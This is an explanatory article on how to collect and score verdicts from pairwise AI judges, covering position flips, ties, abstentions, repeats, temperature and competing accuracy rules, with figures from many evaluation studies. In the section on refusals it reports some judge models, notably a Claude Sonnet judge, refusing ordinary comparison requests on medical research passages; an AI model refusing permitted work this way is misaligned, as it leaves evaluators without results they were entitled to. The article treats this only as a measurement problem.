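# Scoring Pairwise AI Judges When They Abstain, Tie or Contradict Themselves

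## What a pairwise judge returns and why its score is a choice

A pairwise judge is an AI model that reads a prompt and two responses and reports which response is better. The judge is normally a large language model following written instructions, sometimes with extra training for the task. Evaluators turned to AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write, such as essays, business memos and advice, has no answer key for a program to check it against. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), distinguishes pairwise judging from pointwise judging, in which the model sees a single response and usually gives it a score.

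Human experts also make pairwise comparisons. In GDPval, a benchmark of workplace tasks, a specialist sees a task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a human professional. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the result as a win, a tie or a loss for the model.

Evaluators use pairwise judges to rank models. One example is AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects with thousands of source files. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task, once on the quality of the analysis and once on presentation, and returns a preferred submission or a tie. Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank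 chess players.

Developers also use pairwise judges to supply preferences for training, often by way of a reward model. A reward model usually learns from pairwise preferences to score responses, and developers use its scores to train another model. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models and judges as closely related. A typical reward model outputs a number, while a judge writes out a verdict, but both can serve as training signals.

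Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, train small models for role-play without a separate reward model. They sample several responses to a prompt, pair them off and ask a judge to pick the better one in each pair, showing it every pair in both orders. A response earns a reward if it wins both times and a penalty if it loses both times. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair drops out of that training step, so the rule for scoring contradictory verdicts also determines which pairs the model learns from.

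### Where the right answers come from

To measure how good a judge is, an evaluator needs pairs for which the right verdict, called the gold label, is already known. Gold labels come from either an objective check or human raters.

JudgeBench takes the first route. Tan and colleagues had a strong model, GPT-4o, answer hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, and kept the questions on which it gave at least one correct and one incorrect response. A program checked the answers, and a second model looked for responses that had failed the check only because of their formatting. This produced 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Tan and colleagues labelled the pairs by correctness rather than human preference because crowdworkers judging a difficult proof or program may favour whichever response is longer or sounds more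 plausible.

MT-Bench, an older and widely used benchmark, takes its labels from expert human preferences. The same judge can perform quite differently against the two kinds of label. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on several benchmarks, correcting each judge's agreement with the gold labels for the agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

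The gold labels also determine whether a tie can be correct. On JudgeBench it can't, since one response in each pair is wrong. MT-Bench's human labels include ties, so a judge that returns one can be right. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, has a subset of prompts with several valid answers. On these prompts, a good reward model should score every correct response above every incorrect one and give the correct ones fairly similar scores.

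### One pair in both orders

The judge reads one response first and the other second, and these two positions are called slots. The verdict can depend on which response is in which slot, so a careful evaluator has the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One response says Canberra, the other says Sydney, and the gold label is Canberra. The possible outcomes are these, and the last three rows can also occur with the columns exchanged:

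| Verdict with Canberra in the first slot | Verdict with Sydney in the first slot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Right twice |
| Sydney | Sydney | Wrong twice |
| Canberra | Sydney | Flip: the first slot wins both times |
| Sydney | Canberra | Flip: the second slot wins both times |
| Tie | Tie | Tie in both orders |
| Tie | Canberra or Sydney | Tie in one order |
| Judge declines to answer | Any verdict or none | Abstention |
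| Software finds no verdict in the output | Any verdict or none | Unreadable answer |

Picking the correct response in both orders is good evidence that a judge can tell the responses apart, but it is weaker than it looks, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would do so on a quarter of all pairs. It would also be wrong twice on a quarter and flip on the remaining half. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open models on JudgeBench pairs and found that when a judge picked the same response in both orders, that response was correct only 60–69% of the time. The rest were stable errors, which swapping the order can't detect.

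### Flips

A flip is a pair on which the judge changes its preferred response when the two responses swap positions. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for flips and found a median rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Smaller models can do far worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

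A flip has two possible causes. The judge may have a position preference, a tendency to choose one slot whatever it contains. A judge that always chose the first slot would flip on every pair. Or the judge's verdicts may vary randomly, so that it might have changed its verdict even if the responses had stayed where they were.

A judge's verdicts vary randomly between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran the same comparisons ten times with the temperature at zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used closely matched responses and a higher temperature, and found that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same comparison. Yagubyan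 calls this a flip rate, but the order of the responses varied at random between trials, so the figure mixes the effect of order with chance.

Repeating a pair in the same order helps separate the causes of a flipped verdict. When Shaik and colleagues did this for 100 pairs, none of their four judges changed any verdicts, whereas swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. For those judges, the flips came from the order. This doesn't establish that they generally favor one position, because the order may favor the first response in one pair and the second in another.

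A judge can also give highly repeatable verdicts and still strongly favor one position. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 (1 is perfect) and the strongest position preference of all 21 judges. An evaluator who only reran it with the answers in the same order would have missed that preference and thought the judge excellent.

### Ties, abstentions and unreadable answers

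A tie is a verdict that the two responses are equally good, and it can be wrong. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish ties on equivalent responses, ties on borderline pairs where human raters are also unsure, and ties on pairs with a real difference that the judge missed. To study the last kind, they built 100 pairs in which both responses reached the same correct answer but one left out or weakened a step in its evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the fuller response in 91 of the 100 pairs. Zhao and colleagues tried to remove a bias by giving judges stricter instructions to ignore citations and formatting, but this led judges to call ties on such pairs.

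Sometimes the answer scale produces a tie between responses that the judge can tell apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines a judge that scored each response separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so many pairs tied. When the judge directly compared the responses in 3,662 tied pairs where the reference labels favored one response, it chose a side on 97.9% of them and achieved 78.5% accuracy.

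A tie in only one order is harder to interpret. The judge may detect a small difference, which position bias turns into a choice in one order and cancels in the other. Tan and colleagues count a correct choice plus a tie as a correct verdict, and two ties as an error.

An abstention is a refusal to give a verdict. Unlike a tie, it doesn't mean the judge rated the responses as equal; one may be much better, and the judge may be unable to tell which. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that score responses involving images, let judges answer "N/A" when the instruction or the response was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. It excluded those cases from the scores and reported their share separately. On one category of deliberately altered samples, two judges abstained nearly half the time. Judges may also have different reasons for not choosing a side. A single reject option would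 hide the reason, so *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives them a separate "conflicting" verdict.

The literature uses these words loosely. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift towards ties as one towards abstention, and the study of best-of-N decisions also describes judges as abstaining through ties. Flips are also confused with ties. Li and colleagues report a common practice of asking in both orders and labelling contradictory results a "tie". The judge in that case gave two definite verdicts, one of them wrong, and never rated the responses equal.

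Unreadable answers often reflect the set-up more than the pair. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, software could extract no verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs. The judge had to give its verdict after a free-text explanation, and some explanations looped until they hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. It makes sense to count such failures separately from abstentions, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does. Discarding them can also limit how far the results apply. Shaik and colleagues kept only the 534 of 620 pairs on which all four judges gave usable answers in both orders, so their flip rates may not hold for the other 86.

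### Ten pairs, several scores

Suppose a judge that never ties or abstains compares ten pairs, each in both orders. It is right both times on five pairs, wrong both times on two, and changes its choice when the order changes on three. Its accuracy depends on how we count those three pairs.

| What happens to the three flips | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each earns half credit | 6.5 out of 10 | 65% |
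| Each earns no credit | 5 out of 10 | 50% |
| The evaluator leaves them out | 5 out of 7 | 71% |

An evaluator who ran only one order would not see the flips. Each of those three pairs would count as right or wrong depending on which slot held the better response, so the score could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

Suppose a second judge is right in both orders on six of the pairs and wrong in both orders on the other four. It never flips, so it scores 60% however the evaluator treats flips. With the same verdicts, the first judge scores higher than the second if flips earn half credit (order-averaged accuracy) and lower if they earn nothing (both-orders accuracy).

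These rules answer different questions, so no single one is correct for every purpose. Half credit gives the expected accuracy of a single verdict when the responses are shown in random order. No credit gives the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better response in both orders. Tan and colleagues choose this rule because they take a contradiction as a sign that the judge is guessing or can't reliably tell the responses apart. Leaving flips out gives the judge's accuracy on the pairs where it picks the same response in both orders. That figure probably overstates its accuracy on all ten pairs, since the excluded pairs are the ones it had trouble with. This matters less to Cao and colleagues, who drop contradictory pairs because they need a clear winner to train on and aren't trying to measure the judge.

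Psychophysics, the measurement of perception, met the same problem with human observers. In its forced-choice method, an observer compares two stimuli and must pick one (the brighter light, say), guessing when unsure. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* that order effects and biased guessing distort the results. They propose bringing back a third answer, "equal", which Gustav Fechner, the field's nineteenth-century founder, used widely.

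## Collecting the verdicts: orders, repeats and answer options

An evaluator can compute all three scores for the ten pairs only from a record that keeps every verdict separate. A run that stores one combined winner per pair has already settled what a flip is worth. These steps keep the choice open:

1. Show every pair in both orders. Store the slot the judge chose and the response that was in it.
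2. Repeat each order, at least on a random sample of the pairs.
3. Decide whether the judge may call a tie or abstain, and tell it what each answer means.
4. Save the probability of each possible answer, if the provider exposes it.
5. Before the run, write down how to code refusals, unreadable outputs and failed requests.

Storing both the slot and the response helps avoid confusing a judge's preference for a slot with a preference for its own output. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini gave response A the most verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, and attributes this to a preference for the first slot. But response A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself, and Yagubyan concedes that a preference for its own output could explain part of the result.

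### What a swap alone can't show

Suppose a judge picks response X over response Y with probability 0.7, whichever slot X is in, so it has no position preference. When an evaluator shows it the pair once in each order, it picks X and then Y with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and Y and then X with the same probability. It therefore picks a different response the second time in 42% of cases.

Asking the same judge twice in the same order would also produce different answers 42% of the time. The three judges below all flip at the same rate, and we can distinguish them only by repeating comparisons in the same order.

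| Judge | Flips when the order changes | Disagrees with itself in the same order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks X with probability 0.7 in either slot | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| Picks X with probability 0.9 in the first slot and 0.6 in the second | 42% | 33% | 9 points |
| Always picks the first slot on 42% of pairs, and always picks the same response on the rest | 42% | 0% | 42 points |

The last column has a simple meaning. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks X when X is in the first slot, and p₂ the probability when X is in the second. Without ties, the rates for one pair are:

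- Flips: F = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)
- Disagreement between repeats, averaged over the two orders: R = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)
- Difference: F − R = (p₁ − p₂)²

The excess of flips over ordinary disagreement is therefore the square of the order effect, so effects in opposite directions on different pairs don't cancel. To find out whether the judge generally favors one slot, the evaluator needs the signed average of p₁ − p₂, which lets opposite effects cancel.

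The formula also shows why both orders need repeats. A judge might pick X half the time when X is first and always when X is second. Its verdict would then change in 50% of order swaps. If the evaluator repeated only the order with X first, the repeats would also disagree 50% of the time, so the comparison would show no order effect. Repeating both orders gives an average disagreement of 25%, and the gap between that and the 50% flip rate reveals the effect.

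Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, apply the same reasoning to reworded instructions. They gave 25 judges each item under two wordings, issued each wording twice, and subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on the repeats from its agreement across wordings. In the two pairwise tasks, out of four, rewording lowered agreement by more than the repeats would predict. The extra drop averaged 4.5 percentage points when judges chose the better of two responses and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same developer, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that either drop exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

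Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn against trusting a small difference from a noisy judge, because randomness pulls p₁ and p₂ towards each other. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a difference of 64 points, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 4. They therefore report results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time but draw no conclusions from them. They chose the 90% threshold by judgment after a pilot in which a misconfigured setting had hidden the whole effect.

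### How many repeats, and under which settings

Two runs in each order are enough to estimate F and R for a whole benchmark, because chance errors on single pairs average out. Not every pair needs repeating. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses in both orders, then ran both orders twice more on 500 of those pairs. The repeats added 2,000 requests per judge to the original 8,000. All the judging, including a development set, cost about $157.

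Settling the verdict on a particular pair takes more trials. Yagubyan sampled from 50 trials per question to find how many were needed for a majority vote to match the majority of all 50. One trial matched 87% of the time, three matched about 90%, and 11 matched 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, 15 trials were needed to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority, not with the gold label. The trials also mixed the two answer orders at random, so adding more cannot settle a pair on which the judge chooses by position alone.

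Each repeat has to be a newly generated output. Norman and colleagues turned off response caching because a cache would return the stored answer and make any judge look perfectly stable.

Temperature also affects how consistently a judge repeats its verdict. At the default setting of 1, Yagubyan's two judges departed from their majority verdict on 13.3% and 13.9% of trials. At zero, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Zero isn't always the better choice, though, because it changes what a flip means. At zero, a model ideally returns its most probable answer every time. The judge that picked X with probability 0.7 would now always pick X and never flip. A judge that picked X with probability 0.52 in one order and 0.48 in the other would flip every time and repeat itself perfectly, although order barely affects it. At temperature zero, then, a flip with perfect repeats shows that order changed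 the verdict, but not that order had a large effect.

It makes sense to test the judge in the set-up where it will be used. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty and did not expose the temperature setting. With the harness, the judge's agreement with itself fell from 96.5% to 88.1% on the preference pairs and from 99.8% to 68.4% on a task of rating summaries from 1 to 5.

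### Measured flip rates

Studies use several names for how often a judge's preference changes when the two responses swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* calls it intra-pair instability. A verdict scores 1 if the judge prefers the response shown first, −1 if it prefers the one shown second and 0 for a tie. If the judge is consistent, swapping the responses reverses the score's sign, and a tie stays at 0. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which this doesn't happen. Six responses to a question make 15 pairs, so five failures give an instability of 0.33. A tie in only one order counts as a failure, which makes the measure broader than the flip rate.

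The measure combines order effects and random variation by design. Its average over 650 questions barely changed when the researchers reran two judges ten times, but a stable average is little evidence that single verdicts are stable. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the 9,750 pairs would also have a rate within about a percentage point of 50% on most runs. The rate depends heavily on which pairs the evaluator picks. Judges were about 200% more inconsistent when the responses were close in quality, and human evaluators reached 0.332 on the complex tasks.

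*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on pairs of deliberately similar responses. Both responses in a pair contained the same answer and an advertisement for the same product, and differed mainly in where the advertisement appeared. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally, and could call a tie. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the two responses swapped places, ranging from 24.4% for Grok 4.1 to 44.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rate also varied by question, averaging about 43% when judges had to say which advertisement they would be more likely to click and about 25% when they had to say which was easier to notice.

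Ai and colleagues ran each order once, so they can't tell how much of the 31.4% came from order and how much from chance. When asked which version it preferred overall, GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent verdicts across the two orders on 13% of pairs with labelled advertisements and 23% of pairs with unlabelled ones, yet it showed no clear preference for either slot. Its verdicts may have varied at random, or order may have pushed them in different directions on different pairs. Most of the other judges leaned towards the second slot, and Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first.

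Norman and colleagues ran three to five repeats per pair at temperature zero and reported how often each run matched the judge's majority verdict. Two runs can disagree at most twice as often as a single run departs from the majority. Comparing this upper limit on random disagreement with the flip rate shows roughly how much of the flipping could be random.

| Judge | MT-Bench: flips | MT-Bench: most that repeats could disagree | JudgeBench: flips | JudgeBench: most that repeats could disagree |
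|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 1.0% | 36.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 5.0% | 38.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 5.6% | 25.3% | 12.8% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 18.1% | 11.4% | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Almost all of Qwen 3 8B's flips came from answer order. Minimax M2.7 flipped about as often on MT-Bench, but random variation could account for more than half of its flips and all of Claude Opus 4.6's. The comparison is approximate because it treats every flip as a difference between two single runs. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, and these judges might behave differently with reasoning on.

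The table also shows that a judge's flip rate can vary between benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B flipped about three times as often on JudgeBench's difficult questions as on MT-Bench, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less often on JudgeBench.

More recent judges still change some verdicts when the answer order changes. In Han and Kim's study, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts across the two orders ranged from 10.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 21.5% for GPT-6 Luna. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 14.2%, but when Han and Kim ran the whole two-order procedure three times, it reached the same combined verdict each time on every pair. Its inconsistencies therefore came almost entirely from the order. Claude Opus 5.5 was inconsistent across orders less often, yet its combined verdict changed at least once on 13.2% of the repeated pairs. Flash-Lite ran at temperature zero,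 a setting that Opus 5.5 does not accept. Repeats become more necessary as more providers remove this setting.

Flips are common when the judge sees little difference in quality, though how little is hard to say. Yagubyan had the same two judges score each response separately. The mean gap within a pair was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and many pairs with tiny gaps had unstable verdicts. Yagubyan concludes that asking for a winner can amplify a weak or nonexistent difference. That is plausible for some pairs, but the scores are a coarse measure. They averaged above 9, which left little room for higher scores, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The study of best-of-N decisions also showed that a judge can often tell apart responses that it scores equally.

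### Offering a tie or an abstention

A tie option lets a judge avoid guessing when it rates two answers as equal. But judges use ties so differently that the option can affect the flip rate more than the judge's ability does.

Ai and colleagues gave all eight judges the same instruction about ties. When asked which version better preserved the answer's usefulness, on pairs with unlabelled advertisements, Gemini 3.1 Pro called a tie on 91% of pairs and GPT-5.4 on 3%. Gemini failed the swap on 12% of these pairs and GPT-5.4 on 26%. A judge that nearly always calls a tie will look stable, because most of its ties remain ties when the responses change places. But Llama 4 Maverick called a tie on 79% of the same pairs and still failed on 32%, because moving between a tie and a choice counts as a failure even if the judge never reverses its preference.

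The tie option needs careful wording. Ai and colleagues told judges to choose a tie if the versions were equally good, if the difference was minor or unclear, or if they were uncertain which was better. Because of the last instruction, a recorded tie may be an abstention, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. An evaluator who wants to distinguish them should offer separate answers, such as "equally good" and "cannot tell". Later decisions about how to model ties and how much credit to give an abstention depend on the judge having had separate answers to choose from.

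Some evaluators record ties that the judge did not call. Han and Kim let judges answer "tie", but they also recorded a tie if the two orders produced different winners or if either verdict was a tie. Almost all the recorded ties came from disagreement between the two orders. GPT-6 Luna tied on 22.1% of pairs, but its verdicts were inconsistent on 21.5%, so it called a tie in both orders on only about 0.6%. The other four judges did so on 1% or less. Han and Kim describe the rule as one of several reasonable choices, and they released every verdict, so other researchers can apply a different one.

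A forced choice is still useful for testing whether the judge can detect a small difference. If the budget allows, an evaluator could run a sample of pairs both with and without a tie option, keeping everything else the same. Mixing the two formats within one comparison of judges would make their flip rates meaningless.

### Saving answer probabilities

A verdict records which answer won but not how close the contest was. Some providers also expose token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. If the judge gives its verdict immediately, the evaluator can use the probabilities of "A" and "B" to estimate p₁ or p₂ from a single request, and can see whether the probability shifted from 0.52 to 0.48 or from 0.95 to 0.05 when a verdict flipped.

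If the judge writes an explanation first, the probability of its verdict depends on that explanation. The judge may give one verdict a probability near 1 even though a different explanation would have led to another verdict, so repeats are still necessary. Han and Kim's judges explained their choice before giving it, whereas Ai and colleagues prescribed a format that put each choice before its reason.

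Norman and colleagues left calibration, the match between a judge's confidence and its accuracy, for future work. Most providers in their study did not expose token probabilities, but evaluators can instead ask the judge to state a probability. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) did this with judges that decided whether code fixed a reported problem. A stated probability is another output of the model, so evaluators should record it under its own label and not use it as a substitute for a token probability.

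### Refusals, unreadable outputs and failed requests

Sometimes a request produces no verdict. The provider may report that the model refused, the output may not contain a readable answer, or the service may fail before the judge answers. These causes need separate codes because only some of them reflect the judge's behavior.

Missing verdicts were rare in Han and Kim's study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of its 10,000 requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 39, while the other three judges refused none. No judge had more than four unreadable outputs. Han and Kim treated a pair as missing for a judge if either order lacked a usable verdict, and every judge had results for at least 3,971 of the 4,000 pairs. In an earlier trial, a limit of 300 tokens had cut off some outputs before the verdict, so they raised the limit and repeated the trial before finalizing the procedure.

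In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, one Claude Sonnet judge refused about 25% of requests to compare passages from a collection of medical research on COVID-19, and another 22% of its outputs were unreadable. Twenty-three of the 25 judges refused none of these requests. Dropping the refusals would mean scoring the Sonnet judge on a different, and possibly easier, set of pairs, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also compare judges on the items that all of them answered.

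They exclude refusals from their measure of agreement but count unreadable outputs as disagreement, because the model completed those answers. They reject treating a refusal as another verdict, because a judge that refused everything would then agree with itself perfectly. They also count cases where a judge refused under one wording but answered under the other. An evaluator can do the same for the two orders. If a judge refuses in only one order, and keeps doing so when the comparison is repeated, that is an order effect that the flip rate misses.

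Providers flag refusals with different codes, and software that checks for only one provider's code would record the others' refusals as unreadable outputs. Bellibatlu and colleagues keep the provider's original code with every record.

Li used another rule. If an output was unreadable, the software asked the judge once more. If the second attempt also failed, the main analysis recorded the verdict as negative, meaning that the code had not fixed the problem. A sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the result depends on an assumption, left the verdict out. Recording a negative verdict counts an unreadable output as correct whenever the code really had failed. This hardly mattered for GPT-5 mini, which needed the rule for one output in 8,750. Pairwise judging has no natural negative answer, and recording an unreadable output as a win for either slot would create an artificial position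 preference.

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 requests, so Li moved it out of the main analysis instead of substituting another model under its name. Li had sent the requests in random order so that an interruption would not wipe out all the results for one task or system, but random order can't help if failures depend on the content. Gemini 3.5 Flash initially failed on 15 requests, which involved only nine of 250 software issues. Seven requests still failed after retries, and these involved three issues. As a further check, Li removed all nine issues for every system and judge.

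Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs, wrong on 10, and gives no verdict on the other 10. Leaving out the missing pairs gives an accuracy of 89%, but if the judge had answered all 100, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 80% to 90%. An evaluator who uses the 89% figure is assuming that the judge would have done as well on the missing pairs as on the rest. If a rival scores 85%, the evaluator can't say which judge is better without assuming something about the missing pairs.

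Researchers should choose that assumption before they see the results. Han and Kim fixed their prompt, their software for reading verdicts and their rule for combining the two orders before collecting the main data. But after seeing the results from three of the five judges, they changed how a majority vote across judges handled missing verdicts. The original rule had required a valid verdict from every judge, so a single refusal would have removed a pair from the vote. They disclosed the change, and none of their main hypotheses depended on that vote.

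## The scoring rules in use and what each does to the same judge

With both verdicts on record, an evaluator still has to turn them into a score. Leave called ties aside for a moment. Let RR be the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders, WW the share on which it is wrong in both, and F the share on which it flips, so that RR + WW + F = 1. Evaluators commonly use five rules:

| Rule | Score | What a flip earns |
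|---|---|---|
| One random order | Right verdicts ÷ pairs, with one verdict per pair | Full credit or none, depending on the order drawn |
| Order-averaged accuracy | RR + F/2 | Half credit |
| Both-orders accuracy | RR | Nothing |
| Flip counted as a tie | RR wins, WW losses, F ties | Whatever the evaluator gives a tie |
| Flips and ties dropped | RR ÷ (RR + WW) | The pair leaves the score |

Order-averaged accuracy exceeds both-orders accuracy by exactly half the flip rate. This gap is large for a weak judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports inconsistent verdicts on 44% of pairs for Qwen 3 4B. If all of these were flips, the model's scores under the two rules would differ by 22 points. The gap is smaller for current frontier models, but it remains. In *CodeHOI* (2026), a study of AI agents that write code to animate hands handling objects, four judges including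 Claude Opus 5.5 changed their preference on 11.7% to 20.0% of pairs when the order changed, which amounts to a gap of 6 to 10 points.

### Who uses which rule

Running each pair once, in a random order, takes the least compute. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains judges to reason before they give a verdict, reports this single-run score on three of its benchmarks. On average, this score equals order-averaged accuracy.

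Testing a judge in a single fixed order can be badly misleading. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. EvalPlanner, a specialised judge of the same size, was right on 38.2% and 62.8% in the same two orders. Llama was therefore 29 points ahead in the first order and more than 20 points behind in the second. Averaged over both orders, Llama scored 55% and EvalPlanner 51%.

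Order-averaged accuracy tests the judge on both orders of each pair, so the score doesn't depend on a random choice of order. Let aᵢ be 1 if the judge is right about pair i when the better response comes first, and 0 otherwise, and let bᵢ be the same when the better response comes second. Over N pairs, the score is (1/2N) Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ). *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced the LLMBar benchmark, reports accuracy along with an agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders.

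Some evaluators average the judge's probabilities across the two orders instead of averaging its credit. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this with judges that give each response a probability. Suppose a judge gives the correct response a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The judge has flipped, but the average is 0.65, so the combined verdict is right and gets full credit. Only an exact tie in the averages gets half credit. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compares accuracy using one order with accuracy using both, and concludes that averaging makes a result more robust but is not a source of accuracy.

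Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, call both-orders accuracy "consistent accuracy", and Whitehouse and colleagues call it "position-consistent accuracy". It equals (1/N) Σ aᵢbᵢ, where the product aᵢbᵢ is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. Singh and colleagues describe testing both orders as standard practice, and use this score to measure whether judges trained on older models' responses can still judge responses from newer models.

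Results scored under different rules sometimes appear together. Whitehouse and colleagues follow each benchmark's usual practice, so their main results mix one-order scores with both-orders scores. Their 8-billion-parameter judge, J1-Llama-8B, gets 59.2% on PPE Correctness, a set of response pairs with checkable answers, and 42.0% on JudgeBench. Nearly all of this 17-point gap comes from the change of rule rather than from JudgeBench being harder, since the judge's order-averaged accuracy on JudgeBench is 57.3%.

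Counting a flip as a tie is common when the aim is to rank systems and no gold label exists. Han and Kim score a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and their ranking method also treats a tie as half a win for each side. If the judge never calls a tie itself, this scoring gives the same win rate as averaging the two orders. The rule behaves differently when an evaluator compares the judge's labels with human labels, because "tie" is then a third answer that can be right or wrong.

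*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) shows how dropping flips can raise a judge's score. It tests judges on which of two texts better answers a search query, and counts contradictory verdicts as ties. These ties made up between about 24% and more than 45% of pairs, depending on the model. On the remaining pairs, every judge exceeded 85% accuracy and the best reached 93%. Even a judge with both the lowest tie rate and the highest accuracy would have been right in both orders on only 71% of all pairs.

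The judges' confidence would have done little to settle the excluded pairs. On around 75% of them, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, although the two verdicts contradicted each other. If the correct response gets a probability of 0.97 in one order and 0.04 in the other, the average is about 0.5, and a tiny difference then decides the winner.

### JudgeBench's rule for a tie in one order

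Both-orders accuracy needs an extra rule if the judge may call a tie. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues accept a pick made in one order as the judge's verdict if the judge calls a tie in the other. They score two ties as incorrect, as they do a flip.

They read two ties, like a flip, as a sign that the judge is guessing or can't reliably tell the responses apart, but they give a single tie the benefit of the doubt. Other evaluators treat the same verdicts differently:

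| The two verdicts | JudgeBench | Credit averaged over orders, half for a tie | Any disagreement counts as a tie, worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, tie | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie, tie | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, tie | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is Han and Kim's rule, with gold labels added. The second row earns full marks on JudgeBench but would fail the swap test that Ai and colleagues use.

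JudgeBench's rule slightly favors judges that call some ties. Suppose a judge ignores the responses and, independently in each order, calls a tie with probability t and otherwise picks a winner at random. It is right in each order with probability r = (1 − t)/2. JudgeBench counts the judge as correct if it is right in both orders, or right in one and calls a tie in the other, so its expected score is r² + 2rt. That score is 25% if the judge never calls a tie and peaks at 33%, about 8 points higher, if it calls ties a third of the time.

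### What a judge with no insight scores

Four strategies need no understanding of the responses. The table assumes that every pair has one better response and that the judge sees it in both orders:

| Strategy | Order-averaged | Both-orders | Flip or tie worth half | Flips and ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50%, on half the pairs |
| Always pick the first slot | 50% | 0% | 50% | No score, because no pairs remain |
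| Always call a tie | 0% | 0% | 50% | No score, because no pairs remain |
| Always pick the longer response, if length is unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50%, on all pairs |

Chance accuracy therefore depends on both the scoring rule and the strategy an ignorant judge uses to guess. Under both-orders accuracy it can be 0%, 25% or 50%, so an evaluator who quotes a single baseline is implicitly assuming one of those strategies.

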